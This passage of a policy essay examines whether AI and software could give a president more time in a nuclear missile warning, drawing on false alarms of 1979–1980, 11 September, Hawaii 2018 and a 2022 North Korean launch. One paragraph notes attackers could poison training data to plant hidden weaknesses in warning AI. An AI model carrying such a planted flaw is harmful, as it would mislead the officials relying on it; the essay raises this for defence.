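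Blair's five minutes is an estimate that outsiders cannot check against a real attack, but records of false alarms in 1979 and 1980 give some actual times. Two later emergencies, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hawaii's mistaken missile alert in 2018, show how long officials can take to join a call or correct an error.

### Three grades of conference

The fullest official account of how conferences escalate is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two senators who investigated a pair of false alerts. It describes a system with four command posts: NORAD's warning headquarters in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre, and that centre's alternate in Maryland. When the data suggested a threat, or were merely ambiguous, the four posts began a formal conference, which could escalate through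 three levels.

| Conference | Who took part | Held in 1979 | Held January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at the command posts | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officials, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

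A display conference ended when NORAD's commander decided whether the data showed a threat. If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference followed, and commanders began taking steps to protect their forces. As of October 1980, nobody had convened a missile attack conference.

The senators' count of four threat assessment conferences is probably correct. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, lists a fifth on 6 June 1980. But according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, officials had kept the incident below that level.

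For every threat assessment conference, duty officers held about 37 display conferences on possible threats and more than 900 routine ones. These officers were already at their posts. Finding participants becomes a problem only for the higher grades of conference, which officials had used four times in eighteen months or never. The slowest part of the process in Blair's schedule has therefore had the least testing in real events.

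### Who calls the president

The duty officers may have more than one route to the president. Blair explains in his notes to the 2019 schedule that the Pentagon's command centre may first ask the secretary of defense for approval to notify the president and open an emergency conference. If the secretary is unavailable, the centre may go directly to the president or to a White House contact such as the national security adviser. Strategic Command shares the duty to notify the president and may act before the Pentagon does. Its commander might call the president's mobile phone if the two have a good rapport.

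A direct call could save time, but it would also give one commander a very large role. Strategic Command would help to assess the attack, alert the president, present the options and recommend one of them. Hart and Goldwater had advised against combining such tasks. They wanted one organization to judge whether an attack was under way and another to manage the response, because each task would be hard enough under such pressure. They acknowledged that the question had received little formal study, although nobody they interviewed disagreed.

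Blair lists the other advisers as the chairman or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and ten more senior people, including the secretaries of defense and state, the national security adviser and regional military commanders. They take part only "if they get on the line in time", and in both exercises and real events some have failed to do so. Those who join only listen, unless the president asks for their views.

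This complicates the critics' argument about gathering advisers. Blair's sequence can continue with only the president and the briefing officer on the line, so if the secretary of state cannot be found, the president loses that advice but probably isn't delayed. The five minutes would shorten only if officials could reach the president sooner. Connecting everyone else faster would still help, because more of them could contribute before the deadline.

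### Advisers who have never practised

Officials cannot know in advance where the president and the advisers will be when a warning arrives. Some may be travelling, asleep or away from equipment that can carry a secure call. Chambers and colleagues recommend prioritizing keeping conferences connected wherever the participants are. They suggest using commercial technology where possible and providing several communication routes, although some equipment would have to be specially built to work during a nuclear war.

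They also point out that most people likely to take part in a nuclear decision have had "minimal exposure" to the process, a problem that better communications would not solve. Military crews rehearse it regularly, but the exercises usually involve only officials who spend most of their time on nuclear matters. The president's senior advisers have many other responsibilities, and since the end of the Cold War they have generally not made this one a priority. They are used to deciding under pressure, but the unfamiliar terms and procedures could confuse them.

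An adviser who needs the options explained uses up time the president could have spent deciding. Chambers and colleagues therefore call the readiness of advisers an "underappreciated source of time pressure". They propose annual exercises for the most senior officials and better preparation when a new administration takes office. If the president could not attend an exercise, a former elected official or someone close to the president could play the role, so that the staff learned how a politician might react.

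Senior officials are hard to schedule for training exercises, and someone who attends only one may rely too heavily on that experience in a real crisis. Officials may also fear that a poor performance will become public. Chambers and colleagues think these difficulties are manageable if the president takes the training seriously.

The team found some recent improvements. The people who run conferences had learned to make them more conversational and less like an interrogation, and the military aides who accompany the president were better prepared to help. A conversational briefing should make a president less likely to lose a minute working out what a question means, though the briefing itself may not be quicker.

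### Five minutes in March 1980

The best record of how quickly officials could assemble comes from a real missile launch. On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union fired missiles from the Kuril Islands during troop training. The possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m.

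William Odom, the White House officer who later wanted to cancel launch under attack, joined the call within a minute. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, his memo to the national security adviser, Odom (1980) reported that the conference ended after five minutes, once officials had determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. He thought the duty officers might have avoided the conference, but considered it "prudent" to hold one.

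Odom's one minute suggests that Blair's five minutes could be more than officials need to reach one prepared person. It doesn't show how long they would need to reach a president and a dozen advisers, because Odom was a military assistant who expected such calls, and he took this one in the evening.

The conference ended when officials learned where the missiles were going, so they may have spent much of the five minutes waiting for enough tracking data rather than deliberating. A computer that calculated the impact points sooner might have saved some of that time, or even made the conference unnecessary. This possibility supports the proponents' argument.

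The armed forces began taking precautions before the conference finished. According to Odom's memo, the Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30, two minutes before the conference began. The president's emergency aircraft started to move at 9:32. Commanders can take such precautions on weak evidence because they can reverse them.

Odom had received a more alarming call five months earlier. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told him that a warning system had detected a missile fired from a submarine off the coast of Oregon. A radar had actually picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as saying the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". If the missile had been real, officials would have had to find the president,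 explain the threat and get a decision in that time.

### The test data and the faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, simulated data from a test entered NORAD's live warning system and appeared as a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the data came from test software and that investigators could not fully explain why it passed into the live system. It therefore calls the usual story, that somebody loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

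The attack appeared on screens at all four command posts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Ten fighter aircraft took off. The president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president or the secretary of defense on board.

Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official who later became defense secretary, described in his memoirs how the warning reached the White House. Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning and told him that about 250 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to decide, but he chose to wait for confirmation before calling him. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom phoned again to say that the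 other warning systems had detected nothing.

Gates heard this account from Brzezinski and published it 17 years later, so its details may be unreliable. If it is broadly right, Brzezinski deliberately used up some of the president's time to be surer of the facts. He might still have waited if the first report had come faster, so the president would not necessarily have heard sooner. Checking the other sensors faster would have ended the alarm earlier, and the president would not have needed the time.

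The alarm of 3 June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment that inserted the digit 2 into messages that normally reported zero missiles. At about 2:26 a.m., the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed more. The command's staff called NORAD, which had detected no launches. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screens cleared, but then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon began to receive reports of submarine-launched missiles as well.

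Hart and Goldwater write that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Officers gave three reasons:

1. None of the satellites or radars had detected a missile.
2. The numbers did not follow the pattern that a real attack would produce.
3. Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

In November, the second and third clues had been missing or much weaker, because the test simulated a plausible attack and all four posts displayed it. The sensors provided the decisive evidence on both occasions. Computers are good at checking whether a warning message matches the sensor data, which is probably the strongest support in these records for automating part of the judgment.

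In June, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident by letting everyone know there was no attack. But the higher grade of conference had its own procedures, and the emergency command aircraft for the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after staff had recognized the data as false. They wondered whether the same officers would have coped if a real attack had followed the false data.

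Three days later, NORAD recreated the fault while looking for its source, and bomber crews started their engines again. Neither alert came close to a presidential decision. They show that trained staff could reject a false warning within minutes when the sensors detected no missiles, but not how quickly they would have accepted a true one. The public accounts give start times but few durations. Blair reports eight minutes for the two scariest false warnings, which suggests that rejecting a false warning could still take longer than the rules allowed.

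### An absent participant on 11 September

The attacks of 11 September 2001 tested the Pentagon's ability to bring in people from outside the military warning system. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference call at 9:29 a.m., after hijacked aircraft had hit both towers of the World Trade Center. It asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian air traffic, for an update, but got no reply because nobody had added the FAA to the call.

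The centre replaced this call with an air threat conference at 9:37. Operators kept trying to connect the FAA but had trouble with their equipment and with finding secure telephone numbers. An FAA representative joined at 10:17, 48 minutes after the first conference opened and 14 minutes after the last hijacked plane crashed. This person had no responsibility for hijackings and could not reach the agency's decision-makers.

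The FAA would be much less important in a missile attack, and the centre had far more practice in connecting the military commands. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to reach Strategic Command or NORAD. But it does show that reaching somebody who is not on the usual list can take time. In a nuclear crisis, that person might be an intelligence specialist, an allied leader or a diplomat in contact with the adversary.

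The defense secretary's movements are more relevant, because he is one of the first people the centre might call about a missile warning. Donald Rumsfeld was at the Pentagon when a plane struck it at 9:37. He went outside to help the injured and did not reach the command centre until shortly before 10:30. A directory or automatic dialling system could not have prevented his absence, but a portable secure link might have let him join from where he was.

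### Three minutes to know, 38 to correct

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. By 8:10, officials had confirmed with US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, that there was no missile. State and federal inquiries later established that people did not receive a correction on their phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

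The agency had not expected to send a false alert, so it had no procedure for withdrawing one. Its staff had to work out which type of message they could use and then write it. Some people learned earlier from social media or officials that the alert was false, but everyone who relied on the official alert had to wait for the correction.

The military's three-minute check was much easier than judging a real but ambiguous launch would be. The warning had started at a state agency, not with a sensor, so Pacific Command only had to confirm that its own systems showed nothing. No nuclear decision depended on the answer.

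The other 35 minutes have more to do with procedure than with sensing or judgment, and an organization can lose time this way on any step it has never practised. The same risk applies to Winnefeld's delayed response, which a president must be able to cancel. Commanders would have to rehearse the cancellation as carefully as the launch, because knowing that the warning was false would not by itself stop the order.

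### What the people contribute

The people who pass a warning along also bring knowledge that the sensors lack, so replacing them with software is not an obvious improvement. An analyst who knew that the Soviet Union often tested missiles from a particular site would interpret a launch from there differently, as Odom did when he described the launches of March 1980 as "not unusual". A diplomat might know that a foreign leader was on a visit or had just agreed to talks.

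Political context can also mislead. It helped people dismiss the 1980 alerts in a calm period, but it could have made the same warnings more convincing in a crisis. Harold Brown assured President Carter after the alerts that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. But Scott Sagan, quoted by the National Security Archive, argued that officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers or done something worse if the same faults had occurred during serious tension with Moscow or a Soviet missile test.

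People can also decide not to believe a warning. Brzezinski's wait is one example, if Gates's account is accurate, and the calls between command posts in June 1980 are a better documented one. NORAD's commander could end a display conference, and the Pentagon's duty officer could end a threat assessment conference. Doubting a warning leaves less time to respond to a real attack, but it may prevent a president from having to respond to a false one.

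The military strengthened these human checks after the false alarms. The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had previously been required to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack, but under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's report with data received directly from the sensors first. GAO adds that NORAD's commander would personally release all outgoing warning messages. Both changes probably slowed the process slightly, but the Air Force evidently accepted the delay to avoid another false alert.

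People also make mistakes. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command accidentally retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. An automatic check on the message might have prevented this.

### Which steps software could shorten

Proponents can reply that AI would help most with these human steps. If the sensors already work close to their physical limits, there is more time to save in checking equipment, finding participants and explaining the situation. The cases partly support this reply, but they also suggest that much of the benefit would come from ordinary software.

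Automatic connection is the simplest example. A system that called every participant at once, tried several routes, and kept an up-to-date list of secure numbers could save some of Blair's five minutes. Such software might have reached the FAA much sooner on 11 September, but it would not have reached a representative who knew about the hijackings unless somebody had chosen the right person beforehand.

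Permanent connections can save even more time. After the June 1980 alerts, the command posts kept voice circuits open between them so they could quickly identify false displays. This works for duty officers because they are always at their posts. A president cannot stay on a call all day, but a communications team travelling with the president can stay connected and ready to hand over the phone.

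Software could also carry out the comparisons that settled the false alarms. NORAD took a first step toward this in 1980, when it added programs that checked whether each transmitted warning message matched the original, and a display of what the other command posts were receiving. Before then, NORAD could not tell what its own computers were sending them. Modern software could run such checks continuously and report a mismatch within seconds.

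A faster computer might also have helped identify the falling rocket of October 1979. NORAD tracked objects in orbit and predicted where they would come down, but its computers were so limited that it used less accurate calculations for most of the roughly 4,000 objects. A faster computer could compare each radar track with accurate predictions for every known object. It is uncertain whether this would have identified the rocket in time, because GAO does not say how well NORAD had been tracking it.

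The most commonly proposed improvement is a better display. In its 2018 nuclear review, the Pentagon called for new technology to display information and analyse data for the president and senior leaders. Chambers and colleagues compare the existing voice and video briefings unfavourably with the hurricane models that presidents see during storms.

The Pentagon's requirements council approved general requirements for this kind of decision-support tool in early 2018. According to Cotton, such tools were still under development in 2024. No public source seems to confirm that a president now has a finished version, or to report a test of how much time such a tool saves.

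Chambers and colleagues list several problems the developers must solve. The underlying data must be reliable, the tool must work wherever the president is, and the information it shows must not lag too far behind events. The tool must also suit the individual president, and be detailed enough to describe a complicated attack accurately but simple enough to help the president decide. A display designed for planners at Strategic Command might confuse a president who had never seen it before.

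In Blair's schedule, the first briefing takes one minute, so even an instant display could start the president's deliberation at most one minute sooner. The display might save more time afterwards, because the president could look up the number of missiles or the expected casualties instead of asking, and an adviser who joined late could catch up without someone repeating the briefing. If each such question took half a minute, avoiding two or three of them could save a minute or more.

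Giving everyone the same picture can make a false warning harder to recognize. Officers realized the faulty chip's data was false partly because the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon were seeing different numbers. If a single program had supplied both, they might have seen the same false attack, as they did in November 1979. A shared display would therefore need to show where its data came from and give the command posts a separate way to check the sensors.

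Chambers and colleagues suggest a much simpler aid, a handbook they call a nuclear crisis compendium. Officials would agree in advance on what information the president would want in various crises, who would supply it, and what kinds of response the president might consider. The main drawback would be the time needed to write the handbook and keep it up to date. Software could make the handbook easier to search during an emergency, but much of the benefit would come from officials discussing these questions beforehand.

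## Whether a faster assessment is a less certain one

Whether a faster report is less certain depends on how the time is saved. Warning crews could always report sooner by looking at less evidence, for example by waiting for fewer satellite scans or skipping a check, but they would then know less when they report. If a computer does the same calculations in fewer seconds, the report is just as certain.

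### How much evidence a verdict needs

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a way to decide between two explanations while data are still coming in. Manufacturers used it for quality control, to judge a batch of goods without inspecting every item. For missile warning, the two explanations would be "attack" and "no attack", and the test would run like this:

1. The crews choose the error rates they will accept. Call the chance of reporting an attack that isn't happening α, and the chance of dismissing a real one β.
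2. After each observation, they work out how many times likelier it would be in an attack than without one. They multiply these figures together as they go, which gives a running total called the likelihood ratio.
3. If the ratio rises above about (1 − β)/α, they report an attack. If it falls below about β/(1 − α), they dismiss the warning. In between, they wait for the next observation.

Wald and his colleague Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Crews who want a lower error rate therefore have to wait for more data, if the data stream and the way they read it stay the same.

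Suppose a satellite scans every ten seconds, and in a real attack each scan is ten times likelier than it would be otherwise. Crews who accept a false report one time in a thousand need a ratio of about 1,000, which takes three scans, or 30 seconds. If they accept only one false report in a million, they need six scans, or a full minute. (Both figures assume that β is one in a thousand.)

A faster processor would save little time. If the computer takes four seconds to process a scan, it finishes well before the next one arrives, so even an infinitely fast computer would save only four seconds in all. Once the computer has processed a scan, it has no new data until the satellite sends the next one.

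A better model could save more time by drawing more evidence from each scan. The table shows the effect if each scan's result were a hundred times more likely in an attack than without one, instead of ten times.

| Evidence from each scan | One false report in 1,000 | One false report in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times likelier in an attack | 3 scans (30 seconds) | 6 scans (60 seconds) |
| 100 times likelier in an attack | 2 scans (20 seconds) | 3 scans (30 seconds) |

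The proponents' best reply to the claim that speed reduces certainty is that, with the better model, crews could have the stricter error rate in the time the looser one used to take. Experiments in other fields provide some support for this. In *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*, Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2020) built a neural network that estimates the likelihood ratio in Wald's test. On three collections of video, it classified clips more accurately and with fewer frames than the methods they compared it with. They did not test it on missile data.

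The original test also assumes that each observation is independent of the last, but satellite scans often aren't. A sunlit cloud that resembles a rocket plume in one scan will probably still resemble one ten seconds later. A program that counted six such scans as six separate pieces of evidence would quickly assign a high probability to a launch when there was only a cloud. The network that Ebihara and colleagues built can account for dependence between successive samples, but it has to learn that dependence from examples.

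Wald's test has no time limit, but the crews have to report within three minutes, even if the evidence is still between the two thresholds. Under Blair's schedule, they can report medium confidence in that case, as well as high or none.

### North Korea's launch of January 2022

In January 2022, North Korea tested a missile with a manoeuvrable warhead, and American officials acted on a mistaken first reading. Lillis, Starr and Liebermann report in *Early warning systems first suggested North Korean missile could hit US* that early data suggested the missile might threaten the Aleutian Islands or the coast of California. NORAD and US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, dismissed those readings within minutes. The missile came down in the sea between China and Japan. It flew 700 kilometres, according to a South Korean military figure reported by PBS, which is less than a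 tenth of the distance to California.

By then the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had stopped departures at some West Coast airports, and controllers had diverted a few aircraft in the air. According to The War Zone's *Incoming North Korean Missile Warning Prompted FAA’s Mysterious Air Traffic Halt* (2022), the order came no later than 2:32 p.m. Pacific time, minutes after the launch, and the all-clear came 16 minutes later. The outlet's sources described a message telling air traffic staff that NORAD had advised of a threat to airspace from the Aleutians to Los Angeles. NORAD denied issuing any warning and said the FAA had decided to stop the flights. Both accounts could be true if NORAD passed on preliminary data and the FAA acted on them. The all-clear also wrongly placed the splashdown east of Japan instead of west.

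Jeffrey Lewis told Lillis and colleagues that such mistakes happen when analysts try to calculate a missile's path before its engine stops. The War Zone suggests that the missile's fast, flat trajectory may also have made the first classification less accurate. If either explanation is right, a faster computer would only have produced the wrong answer sooner. A better model might have shown that the data were still consistent with a very wide range of landing points. But the weapon was new, and a lawmaker who had been briefed said officials "didn't have a good feel for its capabilities". A model trained on older missiles might therefore have been just as wrong.

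A Pentagon spokesman said afterwards that some early decisions "probably didn't need to get made". They did little harm because the agency could reverse them in a quarter of an hour. In terms of Wald's test, officials can accept a high α when a false report delays some passengers by fifteen minutes, but they need a very low one when it might lead a president to launch missiles. An early estimate that is good enough for delaying flights can be useless for deciding on a launch. Faster software would therefore be safest when used for precautions, as long as everyone who received its first estimate also knew how uncertain it was.

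### Two sensors and a shared fault

How sure anyone should be that an alarm means a real attack also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. The numbers below are illustrative because the warning system's real error rates are not public.

Suppose crews check their sensors a million times, and an attack is under way during one of those checks. The satellites and the radars each give a false alarm once in a thousand checks, and neither ever misses a real attack.

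- The satellites alone would raise about 1,000 false alarms and one true one, so an alarm from them would mean about a 0.1 percent chance of attack.
- If the two sensors fail independently, both give a false alarm together only one time in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). The million occasions would then produce about one false double alarm and one true one, so a double alarm would mean a 50 percent chance of attack.
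- If some shared fault also makes both alarm together one time in 10,000, it adds about 100 false double alarms. Only one double alarm in 102 would then be real, a chance of about 1 percent.

The second sensor is so valuable because it fails independently of the first. If each sensor fails one time in a thousand, a shared fault that occurs even one time in 10,000 removes nearly all of the benefit of having two.

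More reliable sensors would not fix this problem. Suppose better software cut each sensor's false alarm rate tenfold, to one in 10,000. If the sensors failed independently, a double alarm would mean a 99 percent chance of attack, up from 50 percent. With the shared fault, the chance would stay at about 1 percent, because the fault causes almost all false double alarms.

The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. In a severe crisis, officials might think the chance of an attack was one in a thousand.

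| Alarm | Chance of attack if the prior is one in a million | Chance of attack if the prior is one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two sensors, independent | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors, with the shared fault | 1% | 91% |

In peacetime, crews who knew about the fault would be right to doubt a double alarm. In the crisis, the same false alarm would look very convincing, even to people who had allowed for the fault. Those who assumed the sensors were independent would be almost certain of an attack. The starting probability is a human guess, and officials who overestimated the danger would be too ready to believe the alarm.

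### One model or two

A single model that fused satellite and radar data could create a shared fault of this kind. The sensors would still use different physics, as dual phenomenology requires, but the same software would process both sets of data before anyone drew a conclusion. A programming error or a flaw in the training data could then affect the reading of both.

The model might also learn to interpret one sensor's data in light of the other's. This often makes fusion useful, because a faint radar track deserves more attention when a satellite has just detected a plume in the same place. But if the apparent plume is a reflection, the model may classify ordinary radar clutter as a missile. Crews would then see two sensors in agreement when only one had detected anything unusual.

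In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers determined that there was no attack by checking what the sensors themselves had detected. That check would be harder if a fusion model replaced the separate readings with one score.

Using one model for satellite data and another for radar data could preserve much of the independence between the two sources. Each model would produce its assessment before receiving anything from the other. The system would then report an attack only if both models did, under a simple rule that people could inspect. Ideally, different teams would build the models and train them on different data, because models trained on the same flawed simulation could make the same mistake. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal to run several algorithms on the same data would guard against a badly designed algorithm, but not against corrupted data.

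This arrangement would be less sensitive than fusion to weak targets, so the military might still want a fusion model for cruise missiles. It could also use one to count warheads and predict their targets once the separate models had confirmed an attack. The confirmation rule would stay simple, and the more complicated software would handle tasks where independence matters less.

Errors could also enter from outside the warning system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) warns that flawed models could pass mistakes through connected systems, and that leaders may not know AI has shaped the intelligence they receive. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Warning crews check alerts against intelligence,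 but that check is less independent if the intelligence came from a model similar to the one that assessed the alert.

Such an error can influence military action. According to The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly identified it as carrying components related to nuclear weapons. A defence specialist quoted in the article said an analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the report. The case did not involve missile warning, and those involved presumably had far longer than three minutes to check.

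The crews are supposed to be another independent check. Shanahan expects time pressure and stress to make people trust machines too readily. If a crew nearly always accepted the software's assessment, its agreement would add almost no evidence, just as a second sensor adds little when it shares the first one's faults.

### No real attacks to learn from

To use any of these models, the military would need to know the model's error rates. There is no good way to measure them for nuclear attack, because nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile at the United States. Developers have plenty of data from missile tests and space launches, which they can use to train a model to recognize a rocket, but they can't use it to measure how often the model would recognize an attack.

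False alarms are easier to measure, because harmless events set off the satellites almost every day. But showing that an error rate is very low takes a very long test. As a rule of thumb, if a system handles n events without a mistake, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a thousand would take 3,000 events, or about eight years at one a day. Fifty years of archived events, about 18,000 in all, could show a rate below roughly one in 6,000. That isn't enough to rule out the shared fault in the example, which occurs one time in 10,000. Showing a rate below one in a million would take more than 8,000 years.

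Developers can produce millions of simulated attacks instead, but a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. A model may also learn to recognize features of the simulation that a real attack would not have. The false alarm of November 1979 came from test software, so a model trained on similar simulations might well have identified it with great confidence as a real attack.

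Error rates measured on ordinary events would also be a poor guide to how the model would perform against an adversary, who has every reason to cause errors. An attacker could choose a trajectory or a combination of weapons that the model had never encountered, or disguise the first launches as a routine exercise. Someone trying to start a war could instead imitate an attack. The Federation of American Scientists warns that attackers could tamper with training data to plant hidden weaknesses, or craft inputs that distort the analysis of early-warning data. It adds that large models are hard to inspect, so such tampering might spread unnoticed.

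The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing AI on data similar to what it would receive in use, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also proposes having teams attack the software and its operators together to see how both behave. Such tests would uncover many faults, but they could not establish a failure rate of one in a million. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", because no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

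Erin Dumbacher argues in Foreign Affairs that people should stay in charge of warning until engineers solve these problems. Her essay, summarized in Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 judged correctly that a warning of American missiles was false. One of her concerns is hallucination, in which a language model produces false statements. A model that classifies infrared signals would not invent text, but it can also give a confident answer about something unlike anything in its training data.

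Human crews have never faced a real attack either, so nobody knows their error rate in one. But they can notice, as Petrov did, that a warning makes no sense and act on that doubt. Developers could build some of this caution into software that flags unfamiliar data instead of classifying them. The crews would then have to judge the strangest cases themselves, and those would probably take the longest.

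### Accuracy as a way to save time

Chambers and colleagues considered reducing false alarms more important than small gains in warning time. They suggested making the warning system more resistant to cyberattack and continuing to rely on several independent sources. Both measures would address shared faults, which in the example above matter far more than the reliability of each sensor.

They advise reducing false alarms but do not specify how. Crews could demand more evidence before reporting an attack, but they would then report real attacks later and be more likely to dismiss one. Chambers and colleagues describe a failure of this kind, in which a president with too little time does not trust the assessment and holds back, and the adversary strikes again. Better evidence could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, which a stricter threshold for reporting cannot do.

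Supporters who value AI mainly for its accuracy have the stronger argument here. Agahi, one of these supporters, cautions that more information does not necessarily lead to better decisions. She argues that AI strengthens nuclear security only if it is reliable and supports human judgment instead of replacing it.

Leaders also gain time if they trust an assessment sooner, even if it arrives no earlier. In Blair's schedule, a president who waits for radar confirmation then has two to seven minutes to decide. If the satellite assessment were so accurate that the president accepted it without radar, the president could spend all seven minutes deliberating about an attack they believed was real, a gain of up to five minutes. A faster first assessment would save less, just under three minutes at most.

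The satellite assessment would need a very low false alarm rate to deserve that trust. With a prior of one in a million, a single sensor would have to give a false alarm only one time in a million to be as convincing as the two independent sensors in the example. No feasible test could demonstrate such a rate. A president who relied on the satellite assessment alone would also give up the two-source rule, which protects against faults nobody has thought of.

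More modest gains are easier to test. Software that dismisses harmless events processes new cases almost every day, and crews usually learn soon afterwards whether it was right. If it proved reliable over several years, crews might spend less of their three minutes on routine checks and report high confidence sooner when the software did not dismiss an alarm. They would still have to watch for missed attacks, because a filter that correctly discards thousands of harmless events could also discard the first signs of a real attack, and crews could not detect that flaw from its daily record.

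## Whether leaders would use the saved minutes to deliberate

Even if warning crews reported an attack sooner, the president would not necessarily spend the extra time thinking. Proponents assume, in the last two of their five premises, that the time saved passes to the leader and that the leader uses it to deliberate. Several people handle a warning before it reaches the president, and each could use the spare minutes for something else, often with good reason. Chambers and colleagues write that time saved by better sensing "could be redistributed" to consulting advisers and weighing options, but they don't say who would redistribute it.

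### Who gets the minutes

If software let the crews finish their first assessment in one minute instead of three, the two minutes saved could go to any of these uses.

| Use | Who would decide | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the data again, or waiting for more | Warning crews and NORAD's commander | Crews may take up to three minutes |
| Preparing more options | Strategic Command | None found |
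| Calling the president sooner, on weaker evidence | The Pentagon's command centre or Strategic Command | In Blair's account, crews must first report medium or high confidence |
| Moving the president to safety | Probably the Secret Service and the president's military aides | None found |
| Longer deliberation | The president | No minimum time |

No public American rule seems to reserve any part of the half hour for deliberation. The policy of not relying on launch under attack comes closest, since it allows a president to let the deadline pass. Chambers and colleagues advise that conference procedures should "not be structured in a way that would pressure the president" to decide, but this is a recommendation from a research centre.

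Warning crews would get any saved time before leaders do. According to Blair, the Air Force fired crews who took eight minutes to assess a warning, so crews have a strong reason to finish within three minutes but little reason to finish in one. A careful crew would probably use the spare time to make sure the warning was real. That may be the best use of it, because if the crew dismisses a false alarm, the president does not have to make a decision.

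Officials could instead call the president earlier, before anyone was sure. Duty officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. If each had led to a call, the president would have received one about every four days. A president might soon have asked an aide to take the calls, or paid less attention to a call about a real attack. An early call also leaves the president to deal with uncertainty that the crews would otherwise have resolved. In 1979, by Gates's account, Brzezinski put off calling President Carter until he knew more.

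### Getting the president out

Chambers and colleagues see helping the president escape a direct attack as the clearest use of extra warning. In other cases, they expect better warning to be "of only limited utility" in relieving time pressure.

A president who expects to survive has less reason to order a response immediately and can delay the decision, perhaps for hours. Using two or three minutes to escape could therefore give the president far more time to decide than using them for discussion. The government has also tried to ease the fear of such an attack by improving its plans for keeping the president alive and the government working, which does not require faster warning.

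Whether the president gains time to deliberate depends on where the president is, because evacuating could take up the same minutes. A helicopter already waiting with its engines running could cover 12 kilometres in three minutes at 240 kilometres an hour. That might be enough to escape a single warhead, though perhaps not several aimed at different places around the capital. A president running to a helicopter also can't study a display, and may have trouble staying on a secure call.

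Evacuation, like the military's other precautions, can begin on a weak warning because officials can reverse it. The main danger is how people interpret it. A president who has just been rushed out of the White House may find it harder to believe that the warning is false, and in a crisis an adversary might take the evacuation as a sign that the United States is about to attack.

### Software that produced plans in seconds

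In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which give some idea of what officers do when software saves them time. Military staff and commercial software worked on the same planning problems.

In the second experiment, staff and software planned how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The software was about 400 times as fast per plan, although some of its plans would not have worked. According to the Pentagon, the software, after two weeks of development, was about as accurate as the staff.

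Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. At about 300 solutions per problem, an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read those for one problem. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team running the experiments, said this output would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it, so he was describing more attacks at once rather than more thought about each one. But he also wanted the next experiment to show the risks of each plan and what a commander would gain or lose by choosing it, which could help people deliberate.

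In the third experiment, held in autumn 2025, personnel from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked on a wider range of problems, such as rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 percent were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best program's suggestions were valid.

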